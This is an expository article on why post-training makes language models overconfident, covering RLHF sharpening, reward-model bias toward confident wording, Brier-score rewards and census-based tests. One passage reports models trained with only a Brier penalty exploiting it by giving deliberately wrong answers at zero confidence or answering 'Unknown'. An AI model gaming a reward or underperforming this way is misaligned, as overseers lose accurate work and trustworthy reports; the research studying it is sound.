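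Researchers ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models with roughly 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they drew 50 answers from the model, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

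The base models lost their calibration and became underconfident when they worked through mathematics problems step by step, because a model usually can't tell where its working will lead. On grade-school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. Post-trained models that showed their working were underconfident on those problems and overconfident on harder ones. The finding that base models are well calibrated therefore applies to quick answers, and it may not hold for an agent that reasons for several pages before answering.

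### Why rewards sharpen them

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good responses. This stage still uses log loss, but on a much smaller and narrower collection of text. Reinforcement learning often follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the assistant to earn higher rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, training looks for the probabilities $p$ that maximize

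$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the second formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the first. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

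The remaining sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = p^*$.

Suppose the base model splits 60/40 between answers A and B, the reward for A is higher by 1, and $\beta = 0.25$. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 82:1, and the probability of A rises from 60 percent to about 99 percent. If the base model was calibrated, its more probable answer is right on 60 percent of such questions, but the trained model gives that answer a probability of about 99 percent.

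A flawed reward model could favor A whether or not A is right, but training with a perfect grader also makes the model's probabilities more extreme. Suppose the model can't tell apart a large group of questions, and A is right on 60 percent of them and B on the rest. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4. With $\beta = 0.25$, that difference raises the model's probability of answering A from 60 percent to 77, and with a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the probability reaches 99 percent again. With no penalty, the best strategy is to answer A every time, which is right 60 percent of the time. Answering A on 60 percent of attempts and B on the rest would be right only 52 percent of the time.

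These formulas concern the probability of the answer. Stated confidence can also rise separately, because reward models tend to give confident wording higher scores.

### The first comparisons, at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on many sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model's token probabilities were well calibrated, even on sets that were difficult for it. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

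Accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the question format. Both fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can evidently compare listed answers and still be poor at noticing that none of them is right. An agent choosing among listed explanations for an odd invoice could make the same mistake if the true explanation is missing.

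Kadavath and colleagues also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and measured the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True). On answers taken from existing tests, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 100 percent, where it was overconfident. On the model's own answers, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50 percent without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples.

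In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks, such as arithmetic and writing code, they were often poorly calibrated and mostly too low. Training on a mixture of tasks helped. Calibration that a model learns on one kind of question may therefore not carry over to another.

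One short experiment in the same work concerned post-training. A version of the model that had been through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, and the researchers tried to repair it by changing the temperature $T$, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities:

$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At $T = 2.5$, a split of 97 to 3 becomes 80 to 20, and the order of the options stays the same. This single setting largely corrected the calibration on three sets of questions, which suggests that RLHF had sharpened the probabilities in much the same way on all three.

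Adjusting the temperature can't undo every kind of sharpening. In the earlier example, where the reward turned 60 percent into 99, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the figure only to about 85. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that this method can't repair. The method also requires access to token probabilities.

OpenAI found the same pattern in a much larger model. In *GPT-4*, its 2023 announcement of the model, the company called the base version "highly calibrated" and acknowledged that post-training had made its calibration worse. The company also published calibration curves for both versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the two versions scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so a loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain the worse calibration.

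The GPT-4 curves compare only the start and end of post-training, so they can't show which step made calibration worse. Developers have published little since then that could answer this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The evidence on individual steps comes from open models, which outsiders can train and test.

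### Instruction tuning or reinforcement learning?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute most of the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They tuned LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on two collections of requests and responses, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca from 175 seed tasks written by people, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. The researchers cut the collections to the same size and measured the ECE of token probabilities on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

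Training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and the harm generally grew with each pass through the data. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was slightly better calibrated on MMLU than before, but further passes made it worse. When the researchers then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca, they found no significant further harm.

Instruction tuning harms calibration even though it uses the same log loss that calibrates base models, because log loss is only expected to calibrate a model on text like its training text. A model that trains on a small collection several times can fit those examples more and more closely while its predictions on other text get worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca adds to the problem because so many of its examples are alike.

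Their finding on RLHF is weaker than it looks because they ran RLHF with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The instruction tuning that did the most harm changed all the weights. In their comparison, LoRA greatly reduced the harm from instruction tuning, so it may also have limited the harm from RLHF.

Nakkiran and colleagues found contrary evidence when they compared three versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, one with instruction tuning only, and one that also had direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, but its ideal solution is the same exponential formula as for reinforcement learning. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

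Each study followed a single small model through one version of post-training, so neither is conclusive about today's assistants. Together, they suggest that both steps can harm calibration, and that the amount of harm depends on how varied the data is and how much training changes the model.

### Six open models on MMLU

Developers apply post-training and the chat format together, so the format itself could cause some of the overconfidence. The chat format is the set of markers that tells a model which parts of the text come from the user and which are its own replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing each of six models in three versions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with the chat format. They read the confidence from the token probabilities of the letters A to D. These are the ECEs on MMLU:

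| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning accounts for about five sixths of the total increase, and the chat format for the rest. Average accuracy rose from 68 to 73 percent. That gain would have reduced overconfidence if the probabilities had stayed the same, so they must have risen by more than accuracy did. In each family, the smaller model ended up with the larger error.

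The paper describes these figures as covering all four options, but they are consistent only with scoring the option each model chose. With the chat format, the tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 and an accuracy of 58 percent. Scoring all four options couldn't produce a Brier score that high at that accuracy. The model's ECE of 0.42 also matches its error rate of 42 percent, as it would if the model gave nearly 100 percent to every answer it picked.

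Of the 18 accuracies in the paper, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests a small test of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. That is enough to establish the effect of tuning, which is large in most of the models and has the same direction in all six, but not to distinguish values as close as 0.240 and 0.242.

### Four options that add up to 300 percent

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked for confidence in each option separately, which is how they found that models trust their own replies more. They used three measures: P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale of words from "very low" to "very high". The average ECEs over the six models were:

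| How confidence was measured | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Chat format, as the model's reply | Chat format, in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Tuning made all three measures worse on average. When confidence was given as a percentage, all six models had a higher ECE after tuning with the chat format than before. Moving the option into the user's message recovered much of the loss, and when confidence was given on the scale of words, it brought the average error below that of the base models.

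Exactly one of the four options is right, so their probabilities should add up to 100 percent. When the options appeared as the model's own replies, the totals ranged from about 198 to 315 percent, depending on the measure. When they appeared in the user's message, the totals ranged from about 135 to 243 percent. A total of 315 percent is an average of 79 percent per option, though only one option in four is right. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer. The company with the suspicious invoices could ask its agent separately how likely fraud, a clerical error and a genuine purchase are. If the three probabilities added up to 200 percent, at least one would be too high.

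The extra confidence in a model's own replies also appeared when confidence was measured by P(True), where it averaged 16 points, and when it was expressed in words, where it averaged 27. It also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. GPT-5.2 rated its own replies 11 points higher in percentages and 22 points higher in words.

These results are the opposite of what flattery would produce. Models often lean toward a user's views, which would make them more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers presented every option, right or wrong, as the model's own. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their base models had no way to distinguish their own text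 from anyone else's. The chat format supplies that information, which makes it possible for a model to favor its own answers.

The wording of the percentage prompt varied slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for some of the difference.

### When stated confidence beats token probability

An earlier result seems to contradict these figures. A 2023 comparison of post-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probability. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, stated confidence often had about half the ECE of token probability. In the 2026 study, stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.39 even in base models, compared with 0.06 for the same models' token probabilities.

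Differences in design explain most of the conflict between the two studies. The 2023 comparison concerned the answers the models gave. The 2026 study asked for a percentage on every option, three quarters of which are wrong, while its token figures appear to cover only the chosen option. The 0.39 and the 0.06 were therefore measured on different sets of claims.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose, for example, that a model gets 60 percent of four-option questions right. Its token probability for the option it chooses is always 97 percent, and its stated confidence in that option is always 85 percent. When asked separately about the other three options, it states 60 percent confidence in each.

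| What is scored | Average confidence | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the chosen option | 97% | 60% | 0.37 |
| Stated confidence in the chosen option | 85% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence in all four options | 66% | 25% | 0.41 |

Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probability on the chosen answers, but it is very poorly calibrated across all the options. The main error in the last row is that the model gives 60 percent confidence to options it didn't choose, which are right only 13 percent of the time. A test limited to chosen answers would miss this error.

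The confidence numbers in the 2026 study may also differ from what the models would have written for a user. The researchers scored every whole number from 0 to 100 as a possible reply, subtracted the score that the same number received without the question, and took the number with the highest result. The subtraction removes some of a model's general preference for certain numbers. Another difficulty is that base models have had no training in answering requests for their confidence.

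The 2023 design can show whether a post-trained model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are the better guide to whether an answer is correct. It can't show how post-training changed stated confidence, because it did not include the same models before post-training. Stated confidence could also outperform token probabilities without being well calibrated, because post-training had already damaged the calibration of the token probabilities. In the same year, Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.18.

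The 2026 design can show the effect of tuning because it keeps the questions and the measurement method fixed while the model changes. It can also show whether a model rejects wrong claims, which matters for an agent that has to judge someone else's suspicion. Its fairest comparison between the two kinds of signal is between P(True) and percentages, since both cover all four options. P(True) had the lower average error before tuning (0.10 against 0.39) and after it (0.29 against 0.61). Even the base models therefore had better information about the options than their percentages conveyed, so post-training can't be the only reason stated confidence is poor.

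All of these comparisons use questions with known answers. Tuning has had opposite effects on census questions, where the evidence leaves the outcome uncertain.

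## Training that rewards confident answers, and training that rewards calibrated ones

The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's stated confidence depends on how that confidence affects the reward. The reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, even when the answer is bad.

### Reward models prefer the higher number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor responses that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They made two copies of each response, identical except for an added line stating a confidence from 0 to 10, and included an instruction at the start explaining the scale. One copy got a random number from 7 to 10, and the other got one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored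 the copy with the high number higher, for the worse responses as well as the better ones. When the researchers put the high number on the worse response and the low number on the better one, the models scored the worse response higher much more often than they had without any numbers.

A reward model can reward a high number only if there is a number to score, and ordinary training prompts seldom ask for one. Leng and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 8B on two versions of the same prompts, one of them with a request for confidence added to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They also tried two corrections:

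- **A retrained reward model.** They trained the reward model further on responses with high and low numbers attached, so that it learned to prefer the high number on better responses and the low number on worse ones.
- **An adjusted reward.** They left the reward model alone, removed the number before scoring the response, and then changed the score according to the number.

With $\hat r$ as the score without the number, $\bar r$ as a running average of such scores, and $s$ as the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

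$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

A response that scores above average earns more with high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more with low confidence. These are the results when the model answered directly, without written working:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | CommonsenseQA ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
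| RLHF, ordinary prompts | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| RLHF, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| The same, retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| The same, adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

The third row shows the effect of the reward model's preference. When the training prompts asked for confidence and the reward model was uncorrected, ECE rose above its starting level on five of the six question sets, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. A model that learned to state the same high confidence every time would produce this result. Ordinary RLHF did less harm than the paper's summary suggests. In these direct-answer tests, it raised Llama 3's ECE on only two of the six sets, partly because accuracy usually improved.

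Both corrections lowered the ECE with little change in accuracy or in the quality of ordinary conversation. They helped much less with discrimination. On TruthfulQA, the adjusted reward gave the lowest ECE, but its AUROC was slightly worse than chance. Both corrections use the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness, without checking responses against the right answers. The adjusted reward is also flawed by design. Because it is linear in $s$, a model that maximized it perfectly would state 100 percent whenever the expected score was above average and 0 percent otherwise.

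### Why guessing always pays on most tests

A developer who grades answers against a key avoids the reward model's bias, but the usual marking scheme still discourages a model from admitting doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing is better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has about 1 chance in 365. They report that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

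Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer with invented facts. Developers compete on such tests, so they have a reason to keep whatever training makes a model guess. This argument about incentives is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in actual models comes from benchmark scores.

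Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold $t$ in the instructions. An answer then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent (the paper mistakenly says 2), and 9 points at 90 percent. At the 90 percent threshold, an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right loses 2 points on average, so the model should say "I don't know". The threshold works like a user's cutoff, except that the model applies it.

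A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. A model that is 91 percent sure and one that is 99 percent sure would both answer at a threshold of 90 percent. Training a model to state its confidence accurately requires a reward that depends on the number it states.

### A reward that peaks at the accurate number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add the Brier score to the usual reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, it earns

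$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

Suppose the model has a 70 percent chance of being right. The table shows what it earns for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Average | Average under the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

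The ordinary reward pays 0.70 whatever the model states, so it gives no reason to prefer 70 to 95. The new reward is highest at 70. For any chance $p$ of being right, the average is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also gets a higher reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

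The reward has to include the point for a right answer. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that states 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time loses 0.21 points on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence loses nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn to exploit this. A small Qwen model trained with only the Brier penalty fell to almost zero accuracy on all four question sets.

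Too large a penalty can cause a subtler version of the same problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, the best possible average score becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half, so a model scores better on hard questions by giving up. On a reading task with some of the evidence missing, doubling the penalty cut the small Qwen model's accuracy from 63 to 53 percent on the easiest questions and from 21 to 10 percent on the hardest. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

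Tan and colleagues also connect this reward with the threshold test. Imagine that a model faces the same question at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, and that stating a confidence $q$ means answering at every threshold below $q$. If the test gives each threshold the weight $2(1-t)$, the total for a right answer is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and the total for a wrong one is

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

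Damani and colleagues use exactly these rewards, so their method is equivalent to testing a model at all possible cutoffs at once, with more weight on the low ones.

### What carries over to other questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the training would include cases with too little evidence. They tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

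| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the trained task, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other six sets, the error was 0.21, roughly half what it was before training but still about as large as that of the invented model whose confidence was 20 points too high on every answer. In a second experiment, training on mathematics reduced the average ECE on five other sets from 0.45 to 0.25. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks often remains high and that the model can still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

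The prompt also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, but this analysis accounted for less than half of the improvement. Adding it to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered ECE on the six other sets from 0.46 to 0.39. Omitting it from the model trained with the Brier penalty raised ECE only from 0.21 to 0.26.

### A partial failure to replicate

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, repeated the method on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They confirmed that it improves calibration, but not that it does so without reducing accuracy. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the average ECE of stated confidence was 0.139 with the Brier penalty and 0.372 with the ordinary reward. But accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, was 32.8 percent with the penalty and 40.0 percent without it. On one set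 of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7 percent with the penalty and 32.0 percent without it.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident, weight changes that improve its accuracy tend to raise its confidence, while those that improve its calibration lower it. They therefore apply one reward to the reasoning and answer, and another to the stated confidence. With this change, average accuracy was 60.8 percent and the ECE was 0.128.

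The evidence for a general loss of accuracy is mixed. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and on the three easier sets the model with the Brier penalty was slightly more accurate than the one with the ordinary reward. Across all five sets, the model with the Brier penalty averaged 56.5 percent and the ordinary model 57.4, although the ordinary model reached 60.4 in the runs where the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports another comparison on Qwen3-8B, in which accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher with the Brier penalty (65.3 percent) than without it (64.2). The loss of accuracy probably depends on the details of training and occurs mainly on the hardest problems.

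### Numbers that the model never tries

That September 2026 paper identifies a different weakness in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers sampled ten replies per question from three open models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5 percent stated a confidence below 50. This familiar bunching limits what a model can learn from a reward, because reinforcement learning adjusts the model using only the replies it produces.

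The paper makes this precise. If the model states the number $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that number earns $u_i$ on average, and the model's overall average is $J$, then the push toward the number in each training step is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the model gets a question right 30 percent of the time, but states 95 percent confidence in 99 of 100 attempts and 30 percent in the other. Stating 30 percent gets a much higher reward, but training's push toward it is only 0.004 because the model almost never states it. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

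Qwen3-8B's stated confidence stayed bunched throughout training with the Brier penalty. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The paper argues that the model only moves its answers among a few numbers it uses often until the average is right. This is a little too strong, because in the paper's results, average AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after.

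The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on example replies before reinforcement learning begins. For each training question, the researchers sampled 50 replies from the model. They replaced the confidence stated in each reply with the average of the share of the 50 that were right and that reply's own score, which was 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, a right reply got a confidence of 70 percent and a wrong one got 20 percent. They then selected equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. The model learned to state low confidence after wrong answers, but the training did not reward it for reproducing the faulty reasoning that led to them.

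| Training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning, then Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Each column averages eight question sets. As in the earlier study, training with the Brier penalty only partly carried over to other subjects. The extra stage reduced the remaining error considerably, but the ECE was still twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately, did no better than the plain Brier penalty on the other subjects in this comparison (0.32 against 0.31).

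In an earlier experiment, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often its own sampled answers had been right. To avoid teaching the model false facts, the preregistered plan kept only questions that it usually got right, so nearly all the examples had a stated confidence of 95 percent. After this training, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Cacioli then departed from the plan and added the questions that the model usually got wrong. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, but accuracy on trivia fell by about 7 points. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. This second model stated almost nothing but 5 or 95 percent, and those answers were right 22 and 77 percent of the time, so it had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to state how reliable each group was.

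### Is overconfidence inherent?

These experiments show that overconfidence is not inevitable. Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on the same questions in two runs that differed mainly in whether the reward took the model's stated confidence into account. The ECE was 0.03 when it did and 0.37 when it did not. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that further training can also undo most of the damage that preference training does to the calibration of token probabilities. Some ignorance is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But a model can still avoid overconfidence by stating a low number or saying that it doesn't know.

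Rewards are not the only cause. The base model in the first table of Damani and colleagues had an ECE of 0.53 before any reinforcement learning, probably because it was imitating text in which people state high confidence. Training with the ordinary reward then made the problem worse on new tasks, even though the model was never asked for a number during that training. Most plausibly, models start with a habit of stating high numbers, reward models that score confident answers higher strengthen it, and right-or-wrong marking does nothing to correct it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The slight underconfidence of Claude Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench suggests that much larger models can lose the habit too, but we can't tell from that result which part of their training was responsible.

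The Brier penalty can be used only when someone can mark the answers. For forecasts, later events can serve as the answer key. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with proper scoring rules had lower Brier scores and ECEs than the starting model on 965 new forecasting questions. A simpler approach leaves the model unchanged and rescales its stated probabilities to fit past results. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tried this on predictions in biology, but notes that it requires representative outcomes from the same field and may fail when conditions change. The corrections by Leng and colleagues need no answer key, but they depend on a reward model's scores and barely helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Confirmed answers are scarce for an agent that looks for fake invoices, so its developers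 would have to train it on other questions and hope that the calibration carries over.

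## Incomes and lifespans: facts the evidence leaves uncertain

Two experiments tested whether models recognize when an outcome is uncertain, which questions with known answers can't show. The questions were about people's incomes and ages at death, and the models were given only a few facts about each person. Census records and life tables show how often each outcome occurs among people who fit the description, so researchers can check the models' probabilities.

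### Guessing incomes from census records

Cruz and colleagues turned records from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey, into short descriptions of people. In the main task, models were given ten facts about a person, such as age, sex and place of birth, and had to say whether the person's income was above $50,000. Four other tasks covered employment, a recent change of address, public health insurance and travel time to work. The researchers tested 17 models with between 2 and 141 billion parameters. Sixteen formed eight pairs of a base model and its tuned version, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version.

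The researchers got a probability from each model in two ways. In the multiple-choice prompt, they listed "above $50,000" and "below $50,000" as options A and B and compared the token probabilities of the two letters. They did this with the options in both orders and averaged the results. In the numeric prompt, they asked for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000, as a number between 0 and 1. They began the reply with "0." and took the most probable digits that followed, so the answer could not be 100 percent.

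For comparison, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, on the same ten facts from 1.5 million other records. Its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, but it guessed only 82 percent of incomes correctly. That is roughly the best accuracy anyone could reach from these facts alone, so a calibrated model's average confidence should not be much above 82 percent.

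The table gives results for 160,000 people. AUROC here is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a person who earns over $50,000 than to one who doesn't.

| Model | Letters: ECE | AUROC | Stated number: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
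| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Average of eight base models | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Average of eight tuned models | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.90 | | |

Most of the models ranked people well, although they had seen no example records. Their probabilities were much less useful. The base version of Llama 3 8B had an AUROC of 0.81 with the multiple-choice prompt, but only 38 percent of its answers were right. Calling everyone a high earner would have scored about the same, since 37 percent of the people were high earners. The model's ranking was informative, but a cutoff of 50 percent was in the wrong place to separate high earners from everyone else.

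### Underconfident before tuning, overconfident after

Base models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated on exam questions, but on questions about incomes they clustered too close to 50 percent. The tuned models' probabilities were often close to 0 or 100 percent.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The two versions of Llama 3 70B had similar ECEs and the same AUROC, and they were right about equally often, 70 percent of the time before tuning and 69 percent after. But the base model was 7 points underconfident and the tuned one 22 points overconfident, so their average confidence must have been about 63 and 91 percent. If someone set a cutoff of 90 percent confidence, the base model would rarely reach it, while the tuned model would pass it constantly.

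Averaging the results from both answer orders may account for some of the base models' caution, because it can make a bias toward one letter look like uncertainty about the person. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80 percent whichever answer is listed first. It then gives "above $50,000" 80 percent in one order and 20 percent in the other, for an average of 50 percent.

The tuned models' overconfidence is consistent with how rewarding right answers concentrates a model's probability on one choice. Once training has pushed the probability of an answer letter toward 100 percent, that probability reflects how reliably the model picks the letter and no longer reflects how likely the person is to earn over $50,000.

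The amount of evidence had some effect on tuned models' confidence. Cruz and colleagues gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only a person's place of birth and race, then added two facts at a time. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, as they should have been. But as facts were added, the standard deviation of the tuned model's probabilities ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model.

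### Asking for a number

When asked for a numeric probability, a model can answer "0.60" for a person with a 60 percent chance of high income instead of choosing between high and low income. On the income task, eight of the nine tuned models (all but 01.AI's Yi 34B) had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) with the numeric prompt than with the multiple-choice prompt, and the average bias toward overconfidence nearly disappeared.

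Predicting a 37 percent chance of high income for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.233, where lower is better. Only four of the nine tuned models beat that score with the multiple-choice prompt, while five clearly beat it and two roughly matched it with the numeric prompt. GPT-4o mini improved from 0.24 to 0.16, which was better than a simple statistical model trained on the 1.5 million records (0.18) and not far behind XGBoost (0.13).

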